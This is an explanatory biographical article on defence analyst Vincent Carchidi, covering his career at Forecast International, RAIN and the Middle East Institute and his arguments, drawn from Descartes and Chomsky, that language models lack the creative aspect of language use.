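# Vincent Carchidi: career and writing on AI, cognitive science and international politics

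## Who is Vincent Carchidi, and what posts has Carchidi held?

Vincent J. Carchidi is a US defence industry analyst who also publishes on artificial intelligence (AI), cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. He works for Forecast International, a market research firm that predicts how many aircraft, missiles, radars and other military systems the world's manufacturers will build. Earlier he worked for RAIN, a start-up that studied AI in defence, and he has written on technology policy for several think tanks, including the Middle East Institute in Washington. His academic work is about language, moral judgement and what people can learn about the human mind from large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. He has two degrees in political science, the first combined with philosophy.

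### Forecasting military electronics

Edward Nebinger, a US Air Force veteran and former test pilot, founded Forecast International in 1973. According to GovExec's *Forecast International Mourns the Passing of Founder and Aerospace Pioneer Edward Nebinger* (2026), he believed there was enough reliable data to make rational, long-range forecasts for the aerospace and defence industries. GovExec, a media and research company that serves the US government and its suppliers, bought the firm in January 2022. GovExec says those who rely on the forecasts include the US Department of Defense and foreign defence ministries.

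Forecast International's basic product is a report on a single programme, such as one model of radar. Each report contains an overview of the programme, detailed statistics, recent developments, an analysis of the competition and a production forecast for the next 10 or 15 years (Forecast International, 2015). The firm also sells access to a database that combines 15 years of forecasts with 10 years of past figures. Clients can sort it by type of system, region or currency and see each manufacturer's results in units and in money. The database also includes the analysts' written reasons for each forecast, according to the firm's catalogue. An analyst in Carchidi's job therefore has to forecast specific figures for each year and justify them.

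Much of the readership is commercial. A company that makes one component of a larger system can use the forecast to judge how much material and labour it will need to fill its orders. A financial analyst can compare the value of different contractors' likely output to get a sense of which are healthy. Forecast International's *Today's Forecast, Tomorrow's Reality*, a white paper for prospective clients, recommends both uses and suggests searching the forecasts for gaps in the market.

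Carchidi forecasts the global production and distribution of selected military systems, mostly electronics, at Forecast International. The firm's electronics category covers radar, communications, electro-optics (cameras, lasers and other devices that work with light) and electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's signals. Forecast International's *About Us* lists Carchidi and one colleague, Andrew Dardine, in an Electronics Group. Another version of the staff list puts them in a Defense Technologies Group. Neither version is dated, but the firm probably just renamed the group.

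The firm sells its forecasts to clients, but Carchidi's posts on its public blog, *Defense Security Monitor*, give an idea of their subject matter. In 2026 he wrote there about two American radars, the SPY-6 and Lockheed Martin's SPY-7, and about TALIOS, a pod from the French company Thales that an aircraft carries to find targets and mark them with a laser. The SPY-6 post opens with the radar's predecessor, which failed to replace the Navy's existing Aegis system at an acceptable cost. This history matters to a forecaster because customers may not buy a radar even if it works.

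He also studies technology that no armed service has ordered yet. Part of his job is to project which efforts in the US defence budget's Research, Development, Test and Evaluation category will matter most to future defence technology. An analyst can start from orders and budgets when a system is already in production, but a research programme may offer neither, and many never lead to a product. In *About Myself*, a short self-description, Carchidi writes that his defence work "leans heavily" on the transition from development programme to mature, operational system.

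His stated focus within that field is the deployment of autonomous systems in mission-critical situations. An autonomous system acts without a person directing each step, and a situation is mission-critical when a failure would wreck the whole operation. Carchidi holds that such situations impose strict requirements that state-of-the-art AI has not met. His claim is about reliability under these particular conditions, so the same AI could still be very capable elsewhere.

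Of the ten posts that Forecast International published under Carchidi's name between 4 March and 4 November 2026, six concern AI or the companies that supply it to the US government. The other four cover the two radars, the targeting pod and NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command for aerospace defence. Washington Technology, a trade publication for government contractors, also carries two of his articles on military AI and introduces him as an industry analyst for Forecast International. He wrote one of them with Carter Palmer, who covers aerospace and engines at the firm.

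The job's start date is harder to establish. In May 2026, the earliest post that Forecast International displayed in the blog archive was dated 1 May 2025. It concerns Meadowlands, a satellite jammer that the US Space Force had just accepted from the contractor L3Harris. Carchidi may well have been at the firm for some time before then, since an analyst mainly produces reports rather than blog posts. Both staff lists mention GovExec's purchase of the firm, so they date from 2022 or later, but that does little to narrow down the start date.

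### From Rosemont to RAIN

Carchidi earned a Bachelor of Arts in political science and philosophy at Rosemont College and then a Master of Arts in political science at Villanova University. Both schools are in the Philadelphia suburbs, and he was living in the city when the Middle East Institute wrote its older profile of him. His biographies agree on the degrees but don't say when he received them.

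Carchidi's first post that can be roughly dated is an editorial internship at the *National Interest*, an American foreign policy magazine, probably in 2022. The author note under his article for the magazine, *Are Think Tanks Ready for the Age of AI?*, describes him as an editorial intern with a master's degree from Villanova. The magazine's copy is undated, so the year is inferred from other evidence. Another website reposted the text as *Think tanks in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022). In September 2023, Carchidi also recalled that "just over one year ago" he had asked in the *National Interest* whether machine learning was more limited than it seemed, so he was writing for the magazine by the summer of 2022.

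Carchidi next worked at RAIN Research Group, which described itself in a press release as a start-up specialising in AI and defence. Its first reports dealt with venture capital in the US defence sector and with aircraft and platforms that stay at very high altitude for long periods. Carchidi worked on RAINCLOUD, the company's online knowledge platform on defence and AI. The Geopolitics, an online magazine, introduced him as a "RAINCLOUD Intern" at RAIN Research Group. By the time of the older Middle East Institute profile, he was an analyst at RAIN Defense+AI, still developing RAINCLOUD, so the two company names evidently refer to the same business.

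That profile is also undated, but the newest of Carchidi's articles on it appeared on 31 March 2023, so he was presumably at RAIN around then. If so, he changed employers between the spring of 2023 and 1 May 2025, and he could have held another post in between that no biography mentions.

### The think tanks

Carchidi belonged to the Strategic Technologies and Cyber Security Program at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that studies the region and US policy towards it. According to the institute, the programme's director, Mohammed Soliman, led a global team of scholars working on policy problems involving technology, geopolitics and business in the Middle East and other emerging markets. The programme also produced an anthology on cyber warfare in the Middle East.

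Carchidi's title there was non-resident scholar. A non-resident scholar contributes to a think tank from outside and usually has another job, as Carchidi did at RAIN. The scholar gets a platform and an affiliation, and the think tank gets expertise without hiring someone full time. People in this field often hold several such titles at once. For example, in a newer profile the Middle East Institute lists Soliman as one of its senior fellows, a director at an advisory firm, a non-resident senior fellow at a second think tank and a visiting fellow at a third. Such a title alone is therefore weak evidence of how much work someone does for an institution.

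The Middle East Institute credits Carchidi with seven pieces. They include commentary from 2023 on the prospects for AI and on Israel's reliance on border technology before the Hamas attack of 7 October, and a longer report on the Middle East's place in the AI rivalry between the United States and China. Another is the institute's response to a request from the National Science Foundation and the White House science office for public advice on a federal AI plan. The response makes five recommendations, and Carchidi's name is attached to it. Seven pieces in about two years is a modest output, about what one would expect from someone with a job elsewhere.

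The only source for the starting date of the scholar post is The Org, a website that compiles career summaries and organisation charts. It lists the post as beginning in April 2023 and adds that Carchidi produced policy analyses and drafted congressional testimony. Such sites can copy errors or go years without an update, but this date fits the other evidence. The newest article on the institute's older profile is from 31 March 2023, which is consistent with a profile written in April, and Carchidi's dated pieces for the institute begin that July. No similar evidence supports the claim that Carchidi drafted congressional testimony.

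Carchidi's biographies conflict on whether he is still a non-resident scholar at the Middle East Institute. The institute's older profile gives him that title and lists a telephone number for help in contacting him. On its newer page, the institute calls him a "guest contributor" and says it cannot assist with contact requests. The New Lines Institute, another Washington think tank for which he has written, still introduces him by the older title.

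Carchidi's scholar post has most likely ended, though the institute may simply have changed its labels when it rebuilt its website. The institute's own newer page should count most here, because an institution knows who is on its roster, while third-party biographies tend to stay as submitted. The New Lines biography is undated and omits Forecast International, which suggests that it is old or at least unrevised. Carchidi was still contributing to the institute after January 2025, because the federal request for advice followed an executive order that President Trump signed that month.

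Two further affiliations each appear in only one source. The New Lines Institute describes him as a non-resident fellow at the Orion Policy Institute, a think tank, specialising in AI policy, but that biography is outdated and the fellowship may no longer be current. The Org, an aggregator, heads its entry on him with a 2024 NextGen fellowship at Foreign Policy for America, an advocacy group that campaigns for "strong, principled U.S. leadership" and runs a political action committee. The fellowship is plausible because the group does have a NextGen Initiative, but no other source confirms that he held it.

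Forecast International is therefore the only post that is clearly current, because the firm published an article by Carchidi on 4 November 2026, about the contractor Palantir after the US midterm elections. The RAIN post has clearly ended, since even The Org lists it as previous experience.

### A background in cognitive science

The biographies also differ on Carchidi's training. The older Middle East Institute profile lists "an interdisciplinary background in political psychology", while the New Lines biography lists a background in cognitive science, the study of how the mind works, which draws on psychology, linguistics, philosophy and computer science. *About Myself* also mentions "an academic background in cognitive science", with scholarship on structural issues in linguistics and moral psychology. Yet no biography lists a degree in cognitive science, psychology or linguistics, or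 a university post, so "background" must refer to what he has studied and published independently. As far as the biographies show, his formal preparation for the subject is the philosophy half of his Rosemont degree.

In *What Language Models Don't Do For Us*, a June 2026 essay in his online newsletter, Carchidi calls his scholarly work "my tiny contribution to these debates". The debates concern foundational questions in the philosophy of cognitive science, and whether computer models can help to explain how people acquire language. He adds that he has little to argue independently about consciousness. He began publishing scholarly work early in his career, and his author note as an intern at the *National Interest* listed work in two academic journals, *AI & Society* and the *Human Rights Review*.

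## How did Carchidi come to write about both the mind and international politics?

Carchidi combined the two subjects early. In *The Nature of Morals* (2019), an article for the *Human Rights Review*, he used a theory of the moral mind to interpret the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the list of basic rights that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. He has said little about what led him there, but in the acknowledgements he thanks David Traven for comments to "an unknown undergraduate" that made the project possible. Traven is an international relations scholar who traces the laws of war partly to how human minds process moral questions. So Carchidi had contact with someone working on this combination before he finished his first degree, though he doesn't say that Traven suggested the topic. The rest of his path is mostly inferred from the order of his works and the ideas they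 share.

### The moral mind and the Declaration

Universal moral grammar is the theory that all humans share inborn principles of moral judgement. It is modelled on the linguist Noam Chomsky's account of language. Chomsky argues that children hear too little language, and too much of it faulty, to learn grammar from experience alone, so much of their knowledge must be innate. The legal scholar John Mikhail and others make the same case for morality. People readily judge unfamiliar situations, often without consciously applying any rule. A brain can't store a separate verdict for every possible situation, so Mikhail reasons that it must contain principles that generate verdicts. The theory concerns what people know about right and wrong, not how well they behave.

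Carchidi cites an experiment by Sydney Levine, Alan Leslie and Mikhail that uses an old puzzle. A large man is stuck in the exit of a cave, the water is rising, and the other cavers can escape in time only by blowing him up with dynamite. The researchers asked people what the caver with the dynamite intended. Of the participants, 62.5% denied both that he intended the man's death and that he intended to blow the man to bits. They preferred to say that he acted only to clear the exit, although nobody had told them that his motives were good.

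Carchidi also relies on Mikhail's reinterpretation of experiments with children aged three and four. The children could tell moral wrongs, such as biting, from breaches of convention. Mikhail noticed that the moral wrongs all involved what a lawyer would call harmful battery, so the children seemed to have a legal concept that nobody had taught them. The philosopher Jesse Prinz has a simpler explanation, which is that parents punish moral offences more harshly and the victims cry, so children get plenty of feedback about which rules matter most.

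Carchidi replies that Prinz leaves out how the child's mind represents the act. That is a fair point, but the child might do this with a general ability to read other people's intentions, which has many uses outside morality. Carchidi answers that something must still combine such abilities into a moral verdict. He calls whatever does this the moral faculty, whether or not it has its own circuits in the brain. This definition is so loose that brain scans can hardly count against the theory.

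He then applies the theory to the Declaration. If the inborn principles are finite, they allow only a limited range of moral systems, and people from different cultures have more in common than their customs suggest. When they argue seriously about justice and agree on something that fits everyone's intuitions, the result should be closer to the shared principles than the views they started with.

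Carchidi draws on two philosophers to explain how this happens. William Talbott describes a process lasting thousands of years, in which people start from judgements about particular practices, such as slavery, and work up to general principles. John Rawls wrote of "reflective equilibrium", which Carchidi takes to mean a state in which people have made explicit the principles behind their considered judgements. Carchidi thinks the drafters were trying to reach that state but didn't.

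Carchidi draws on the drafting history. The UN's Human Rights Commission had eighteen members, from countries including the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India, Egypt and Lebanon. UN staff studied the world's constitutions and rights documents and prepared over 400 pages of commentary. Carchidi also repeats a story from the philosopher Jacques Maritain about a meeting at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. When someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, the champions replied that they agreed as long as nobody asked them why. Universal moral grammar can account for this, because people may share a judgement and still explain it differently.

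Carchidi says explicitly that the theory alone doesn't explain why the Declaration was adopted. Human rights norms are social creations specific to a time and place, and only the intuitions underlying them are innate. Turning those intuitions into a document took particular historical conditions and a great deal of argument.

Even with this limit, the history is weak evidence for the theory. Diplomats can also agree because they compromise or because they all want peace. The drafters set aside the question of what human rights rest on, and they knew they had to finish before the Cold War made a vote impossible. Carchidi also acknowledges that the UN of the time under-represented the world's cultures. He counts the drafters' disagreements as support for the theory, since people can converge only if they first disagree, but convergence doesn't require a moral faculty.

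He returned to the subject four years later in *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights at Seventy-Five* (2023), an essay for the *National Interest*. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the war in Gaza had deepened doubts about whether universal values exist. Carchidi answers that a government's failure to respect human rights doesn't show whether people share the values behind them. A better test is what a varied group can agree on after long and sincere argument. In 2019 he had mainly offered universal moral grammar as a useful way to understand the Declaration. Here he goes further and calls human rights the "optimal expression" of human moral psychology.

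Carchidi's essay also includes newer evidence from the psychologist Daniel Sznycer and the legal researcher Carlton Patrick, who found that ordinary people's intuitions about justice track criminal laws from different cultures and distant periods. Carchidi is less convincing when he connects people's tendency to assume good intentions, as in the cave experiment, with the presumption of innocence in Article 11 of the Declaration. A charitable guess about someone's motives is very different from a legal rule about who has to prove guilt.

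### From moral judgement to AlphaGo

One passage of the 2019 article anticipates Carchidi's later work on AI. It compares moral judgement with the creative aspect of language use, the everyday ability to say new and fitting things that no stimulus causes. Carchidi quotes an example from Eran Asoulin's work on language, in which a speaker surrounded by elephants can still talk about Federico García Lorca's *Poet in New York*. He used the same quotation to contrast people with a machine in *Do submarines swim?* (2022), an article for *AI & Society*.

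Carchidi seems to have already had a theory of the mind when he came to AI. In the article, he hopes to bring a new way of thinking about AI to the field "with old ideas", which fits this. The New Lines Institute likewise says he applies research in cognitive science to the trajectories and limits of the most advanced AI models.

The machine was AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the ancient Chinese board game Go. In March 2016 it played five games against Lee Sedol, a professional who won 18 international titles. Experts had expected Lee to win, because Go has a practically infinite number of possible moves, but AlphaGo won four games. Researchers who compared press coverage in China and the United States found that writers in both countries described the program in human terms and wondered what it meant for the line between human and machine. The Chinese press presented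 the program as no threat more often than the American press did.

To explain why people reacted this way, Carchidi starts from what Chomsky calls methodological dualism, the habit of studying the mind by standards that nobody would accept in the study of the rest of nature. Nobody thinks that children learn to have an immune system, or that humans could acquire a dog's sense of smell with enough practice. Yet many researchers assume that language and morality must come mainly from learning. Chomsky and Carchidi consider this double standard irrational. Carchidi takes the argument directly from his work on morality, and in the 2023 essay on the Declaration he asks why hearing should develop biologically if moral judgement comes from culture.

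Carchidi then argues that people don't find their own minds puzzling enough. They therefore study the mind by the wrong standards, miss how much inborn structure it has, and end up with a poor idea of human intelligence, so they can't tell whether a machine has it. When AlphaGo plays a brilliant move, they see a human-like strategist and assume that further development could make it match or surpass the human intellect. Carchidi takes his title from Chomsky's remark that arguing over whether machines think is like debating whether submarines swim. The answer depends on how people choose to use the word "swim", so they learn nothing new about submarines from it.

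The article's argument is strongest on AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned by playing against itself. Its developers wrote that it began "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Carchidi follows the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who pointed out that they had built in a good deal, including the rules of Go, a search method common in game software, and a design that let the program recognise a pattern anywhere on the board. Carchidi suspects that methodological dualism, held by either the developers or their expected readers, lies behind the blank-slate claim. A simpler explanation is that the developers were stressing what was new, which was that they had trained the program without any records of human games.

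It's also unclear whether methodological dualism makes people see themselves in machines. Carchidi concedes that he can give only a general indication that it does. He can't explain, for example, why the chess champion Garry Kasparov saw a human quality in one of the computer Deep Blue's moves, while other people responded to its victory by setting a stricter standard for intelligence. His evidence is press coverage and published commentary, which can show how people described AlphaGo but not why. A survey could test the idea. If he is right, people who think that children simply learn language should be quicker to see AlphaGo as human. But people also see human qualities in pets, cars and the weather, so the habit may have little to do with their beliefs about the mind.

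### The same ideas for policy readers

*AI & Society* accepted the AlphaGo article on 28 March 2022. On 16 May, before the journal had published it, Carchidi presented its argument to military readers in *Is Artificial Intelligence Made in Humanity's Image?* (2022), which appeared in *War on the Rocks*, an online magazine about national security. The two articles share the AlphaGo case and several smaller examples, so he most likely adapted one from the other.

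When a person identifies a target in an image, vision and memory work together, and the person can also reason about things the image doesn't show. An automated target recognition system depends heavily on its existing data, which may not cover a new situation. An officer who believes that the system "recognises" targets as a person does may trust it just when it is likely to fail, and that mistake could get people killed. Carchidi also cites the researcher Elsa Kania, who reported that some Chinese officials took AlphaGo's victories as a sign that AI could handle the kind of strategy that war requires. He thinks they oversimplified war and overrated the machine.

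His remedy is to include cognitive science in military education on AI, so that personnel can compare the machines with an account of human intelligence. It would also make them more sceptical of contests between people and machines, such as the simulated dogfights in which a Pentagon research agency pitted an AI against an F-16 pilot. Carchidi compares these contests to teaching humans the waggle dance that bees use to communicate. Some people might dance well, but they would learn nothing about the mental life of bees. The comparison is a little unfair, because an air force wants to know whether the AI can win, however it does so. He also gives no evidence that officers who study cognitive science judge AI any better.

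*War on the Rocks* asked him to look back on the article three years later. By then defence organisations had turned to language models, which handle a far wider range of tasks than AlphaGo. In *The Evolution of How We Interpret (and Misinterpret) AI* (2025), Carchidi describes how the Pentagon's AI office set up Task Force Lima in 2023 to work out what to do with these models. He also points to a July 2025 White House plan that called for AI research and talent hubs at senior military colleges. He still wants cognitive science in military education, and sees the best opportunities at those colleges and in anything involving autonomous systems. He reasons that humans should study themselves because they are the only example they have of fully autonomous behaviour.

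Carchidi published his 2022 essay on think tanks soon after the first *War on the Rocks* article. In it, he asks whether foreign policy analysts understand the technologies they assess, or whether they bring in unexamined assumptions and add to the hype. He wants think tanks to span "the worlds of science and human relations" as well as policy.

He also questions how the profession recruits. He asks whether a degree from Georgetown or Johns Hopkins helps a young analyst because of the curriculum or because it signals that the analyst will fit in, and whether interns learn the important work of the century or just the rituals of Washington. Carchidi had been an intern with a degree from a school less prominent in foreign policy, so he may be expressing some personal frustration. The essay is also the closest he comes to explaining why one person should write about both subjects, as it calls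 for analysts who understand both the science and the politics, much like the analyst he was trying to become.

He returned to the point about unexamined assumptions in *Should Strategists Worry About the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), an article for *Military Strategy Magazine*. Military planners who build AI into their long-term plans, he argues, take it for granted that machines can reproduce biological intelligence. Some philosophers and AI experts deny this, because they think computation alone can never produce understanding. Carchidi wants strategists to know that their plans depend on this dispute, though he doesn't try to settle it.

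In another 2023 essay, for The Geopolitics, he criticized the assumptions of realists, the international relations scholars who hold that states must look after themselves because no authority stands above them. He compared them with the twentieth-century researchers who tried to teach apes human languages. One ape, Koko the gorilla, became a celebrity for her use of sign language. For years intelligent people believed that such apes were conversing, when they often fumbled through their signs to get more food. The researchers had projected human meanings onto the animals, much as Carchidi thinks commentators did with AlphaGo.

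Carchidi suggests that realists may do something similar with history. The realist Kenneth Waltz saw a "striking sameness" in international life over thousands of years, and Graham Allison uses a war in ancient Greece to interpret the present. Carchidi thinks that some scholars perceive this sameness intuitively and find arguments for it afterwards. He wants them to examine that perception, not to abandon realism. But he has no direct evidence of how realists form their views, and an intuition can be correct. His criticism is also in tension with his own work, because universal moral grammar also claims that something stays the same through the ages.

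Later that year, in the *National Interest* essay on the Declaration, he argued that even if states are as self-interested as realists think, human rights may still rest on an innate morality. He thinks it is a mistake to treat states' behaviour as evidence about how people make moral judgements, which he considers a question for cognitive science.

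## What does Carchidi argue about language models and the human mind?

Carchidi argues that people use language freely and that language models don't, however good their output is. Earlier, in *Do submarines swim?*, he mainly tried to explain why people see minds in machines. Since 2024 he has concentrated on what Chomsky calls the creative aspect of language use, which he argues machines lack. He made this argument in *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (2024), an article for the journal *Biolinguistics*, and has developed it in an essay and a preprint.

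### From Descartes to Chomsky

In 1637 René Descartes asked how anyone could tell a real person from a machine that looked and moved like one. He believed that nature worked mechanically, through parts that push on one another, so the human body was a kind of machine. He thought an engineer might build a device that uttered words, even in response to objects acting on it. But he thought it could never arrange words in varied ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. He took this ability as a sign of a soul.

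Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, described in 1668 what would convince him that another body had a mind. Its signs would have no fixed connection to its state or surroundings, would fit the signs he made, and would give him new ideas related to what he was already thinking.

Chomsky revived these observations in the 1960s without the soul. Carchidi extracts three conditions from them, and language use is creative only if it meets all three at once:

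- It is free of stimulus, because a situation may prompt a remark but doesn't cause it.
- It is unbounded, because there is no fixed list of things a person can say.
- It is appropriate, because other people recognise the remark as fitting and might have said something similar.

Suppose two strangers are waiting for a bus in heavy rain, and one says, "My grandmother would have been out planting onions in this." The rain may have prompted the remark but didn't force it, since the speaker could have complained about the bus or kept quiet. Probably neither has heard that sentence before, yet the listener sees at once why it fits. Someone who said it whenever it rained would fail the first condition, and someone who blurted out a random sentence would fail the third.

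### Language models as theories of language

Descartes could not explain how a finite body could produce unlimited speech. Alan Turing supplied part of the answer in the 1930s, when he showed that a single machine with a fixed structure could carry out any computation. Generative linguists could then separate competence, the mental system that makes an unlimited number of sentences possible, from performance, which is what a person does with that system on a given occasion. They study competence and mostly leave performance aside.

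Carchidi defends this division. The free use of language seems to be neither determined nor random, and he thinks science has little to offer on such things. Chomsky suspects that human minds may never be able to explain it. Linguists therefore lowered their expectations and studied the part they could. Carchidi holds that any theory of language must address free use, if only by giving a reason to set it aside. He thinks language models don't do this, which makes them weak as theories.

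Carchidi's main opponent is Steven Piantadosi, who argued in 2023 that language models are genuine theories of language and refute Chomsky's approach. Piantadosi thinks language is like a stock market, which researchers have to simulate because it can behave in ways that nobody could work out from the simple rules each trader follows. He thinks language models are successful simulations of language. Carchidi replies that matching a lot of data doesn't explain how people use language. He says linguists idealise because they can't explain ordinary speech in full.

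He also answers Pablo Contreras Kallens and colleagues, who see the models as proof that exposure alone is enough to learn grammatical language. They concede that models aren't language users, because models lack the abilities that support social interaction. Carchidi agrees that models aren't language users, but his reason is that they aren't creative. In June 2026 he added that, even if models do learn language from text, someone still has to show why this explains how children learn it. He also criticised generative linguists for failing to say what computer models are useful for.

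Kyle Mahowald and colleagues take a more moderate position. They distinguish knowing the rules and patterns of a language from using it in real situations, and credit models with much of the first ability but not the second. They suggest that future systems might gain the second ability by combining specialised modules, as the brain does. Carchidi thinks they underestimate the task because nobody has a theory that lists every situation and the remarks that would suit it, so it is unclear what engineers should build.

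Generative linguistics doesn't explain free use either, which weakens Carchidi's argument. Like generative linguists, Piantadosi could set free use aside and offer language models as theories of sentence structure alone. Carchidi would want him to justify that choice, but Piantadosi could give the same justification as Chomsky.

Evidence about grammar is more damaging to Piantadosi, and it doesn't depend on the creative aspect. Julie Kallini and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on artificial languages that break the patterns of human ones. The models learned these languages, though less efficiently than natural ones. Carchidi counts their success as a real difference from people, who can treat such a language only as a puzzle. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a statement by generative linguists, likewise stresses that humans readily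 tell real languages from impossible ones.

### The verdict on chatbots

In *Rescuing Mind from the Machines* (2025), an essay for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, Carchidi tests language models against each condition. He judges them stimulus-controlled, because a model turns an input into an output by a process that it can't alter. He calls them only weakly unbounded, because they can produce new strings of words but he doubts that they pair those strings with meanings, as a person does when expressing a thought. He considers them appropriate only in a functional sense. Developers train chatbots to give answers that users find helpful and acceptable, and the answers suit the situation because they serve that purpose, whereas a person's remark can be fitting without serving any particular goal.

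The verdict of weak unboundedness has the poorest support. Carchidi points out that models make errors, follow instructions inconsistently and learn very differently from children. He also cites a 2025 study by Elliot Murphy and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's o3 failed to represent basic principles of linguistic structure. OpenAI has since replaced o3, so the study provides little evidence about current models. Errors are also weak evidence, since people make them and still mean what they say.

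Carchidi remarks in passing that language models, unlike people, are confined to a pre-sorted list of words, phrases or sentences. That is hard to reconcile with his concession that they generate new text. A model does choose from a fixed set of word pieces, but it can combine them into new text, just as English speakers do with 26 letters.

The psychologist Gary Lupyan would reject the whole approach. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), he argues that proficient use is what counts. His five-year-old uses language very well but can't explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. He would say the same of a model that can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

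Carchidi had already objected to the Turing test in 2024, arguing that the machine has no choice about taking part, so a stimulus controls it from start to finish. He and Lupyan both ask whether models use language, but Lupyan is asking about their skill with it, while Carchidi is asking whether they use it freely. A model could be fully skilled with language without having any freedom in how it uses it.

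### Productivity and creativity

Carchidi's 2026 preprint, *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*, relies on this difference. The title comes from Chomsky's summary of Descartes, in which a machine can be impelled to act but not inclined to, while a person often feels inclined to act without being compelled. The preprint's argument is stronger than the essay's because it no longer depends on models making mistakes.

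Carchidi defines productivity as the power to combine given elements into new structures under a system of rules. He defines creativity as the use of that power in ways that fit the situation without depending on an identifiable stimulus. He thinks people keep mistaking gains in productivity for gains in creativity. In 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2 as far from usable. By 2023, GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored in the bottom 10%. Carchidi credits this progress to developers who shaped the models' output to meet human judgements. On this account, a good answer means the tool is working and a bad one means it is malfunctioning.

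*Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* (2023), an earlier paper by others, sets out three possible responses to machines that use language fluently. People must insist that machine language will always differ from human language in vital respects, accept that machines think as people do, or explain why a machine can produce language without thinking. Carchidi's preprint is largely an attempt at the third.

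Carchidi argues that AI agents also respond to stimuli, though they seem to be a harder case than chatbots because they use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, starts with a user's request, then gathers context, acts and checks the results. Carchidi sees this pattern in agents generally. In a catalogue of eighteen agent designs by Yue Liu and colleagues, every agent serves identifiable human goals. Some are designed to anticipate what a user wants, and others react when a camera detects movement. He counts the data these agents receive as stimuli, even if they act on it much later.

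One of his examples is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days the agents had written over 120,000 posts, some about unions and a new religion called Crustafarianism. The posts were less spontaneous than they looked, because people had to register their agents and direct them to subjects, and the software regularly prompted the agents to take part.

Adding randomness wouldn't make an agent free either. Carchidi compares such an agent to a cockroach that flees a puff of air in a random direction. Nobody can predict its path, but the air still caused it to run.

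Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald are more open to the idea that agents differ from chatbots. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they suggest that an agent may need goals, such as helping a user to write working code. Carchidi would answer that the user supplied the goal. But an employer also supplies goals to a programmer, who still speaks freely, so Carchidi must also claim that the programmer could decide to do something else.

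### Do the new proofs count against it?

Carchidi accepts that language models produce new mathematics. The preprint mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It also mentions that the computer scientist Donald Knuth expressed shock when Claude solved a conjecture. Carchidi expected such advances to continue. By August, language models had begun to refute long-standing conjectures and to solve long-open problems with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, as the mathematician Benjamin Collas noted in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026).

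None of these results refutes Carchidi's view. On his account, a model's proof is a response to an input, and would be even if the model understood that the proof was correct. It follows that no proof could count against his view, however hard the problem or important the result.

This makes the view consistent but moves it away from Descartes, who proposed a test that anyone could carry out by talking to the machine. Under Carchidi's version, a person and a model could say the same words and only the person would pass, so an observer would have to know what led each of them to speak.

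In 2024 Carchidi allowed that a machine might one day act without prompting and keep making sense without corrections from its makers. An agent that chose its own subjects for months, and talked about them sensibly to people who hadn't asked, would come close to this. But even this agent would fail if he treated every sensor reading as a controlling stimulus. People also receive sensory input constantly, so he would need to say in advance which inputs count as controlling.

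Some mathematicians, for their own reasons, don't equate proofs with mathematical thought. Collas calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and human understanding its product. This gives Carchidi some support, because a machine might produce the results without doing everything mathematicians do. But Collas is describing the purpose of mathematics, which leaves open whether a machine's behaviour could be free.

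### Uncaused, or only too complex to trace?

The other half of Carchidi's case concerns whether human speech has sufficient causes at all. A critic could say that it does, but that they are too numerous to follow, like the causes that move a leaf in the wind. Carchidi replies that this objection assumes the point in dispute.

Carchidi borrows his next point from Chomsky's 1959 attack on the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as responses to stimuli. If someone looks at a red chair and says "red", Skinner can name the colour as the stimulus, and if they say "chair", he can name the chair. He identifies the stimulus only after hearing the response, so he hasn't predicted what the person would say.

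Carchidi argues that complexity also doesn't explain why people, who could say any of an unlimited number of things, routinely choose something that others find apt. He thinks that even a complete map of the physical processes in speaking and hearing would show only what makes such choices possible.

These replies work well against Skinner but don't show that speech is uncaused. Memories and the current state of the brain could cause the remark about onions even if nothing at the bus stop prompted it. Carchidi has good grounds for saying that nobody can predict speech from a speaker's surroundings. The claim that nothing causes speech is much stronger, and the main evidence for it is that nobody has found the causes.

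Language models also weaken the point about fit, because they produce fitting sentences by computation, which shows that such sentences can have a mechanical cause. Carchidi would say that a model's ability to produce them comes from the people who trained it and judged its output. But children also learn what is fitting partly from how other people react.

His contrast between people and models is also less clear-cut than he suggests. A user can predict that a chatbot will answer but usually not what it will say, and Chomsky's complaint against Skinner was about predicting what people say. Engineers can inspect a model's computation and rerun it, which nobody can do with a human brain. This affects what researchers know about the two, but it may not mean that they differ in freedom.

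In July 2026 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a commentary by Chandra Sripada, Andrew McInnerney and Richard Lewis that directly challenges the idea that the free use of language is a mystery. They call language models the first viable scientific models of the creative aspect of language use and list mechanisms that could explain it. Models encode millions of features, which let them distinguish fine shades of meaning and context, and a mechanism called attention picks out the relevant parts of a conversation. The models build sentences piece by piece, so they can produce ones that nobody has written before. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, steers them towards what suits the situation.

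The commentators admit that models often struggle with irony and indirect requests, and that the best ones learn from far more text than a child hears. They treat these gaps as research problems. Futrell and Mahowald agree that linguists neglected the creative aspect of language use partly because it was too hard to study with their methods, and that modern AI may change this.

Carchidi's preprint doesn't cite the commentary, but his distinction suggests a reply. The mechanisms explain how a model constructs a fitting sentence, which is productivity, but not why a speaker freely chooses to say it. This objection is reasonable because the commentators say little about what makes someone start talking or change the subject.

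The case for language models is stronger on appropriateness. In 2024 Carchidi expected that a solution would probably require purpose-built modules and a design radically different from the transformer, the architecture behind GPT models. He acknowledges that models have since become much better at giving fitting replies, though he would call this functional appropriateness. Carchidi talks of uncaused speech, but in the preprint he says that a scientific explanation of ordinary language use is possible, though it might not match current ideas of causation.

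### General intelligence, jobs and danger

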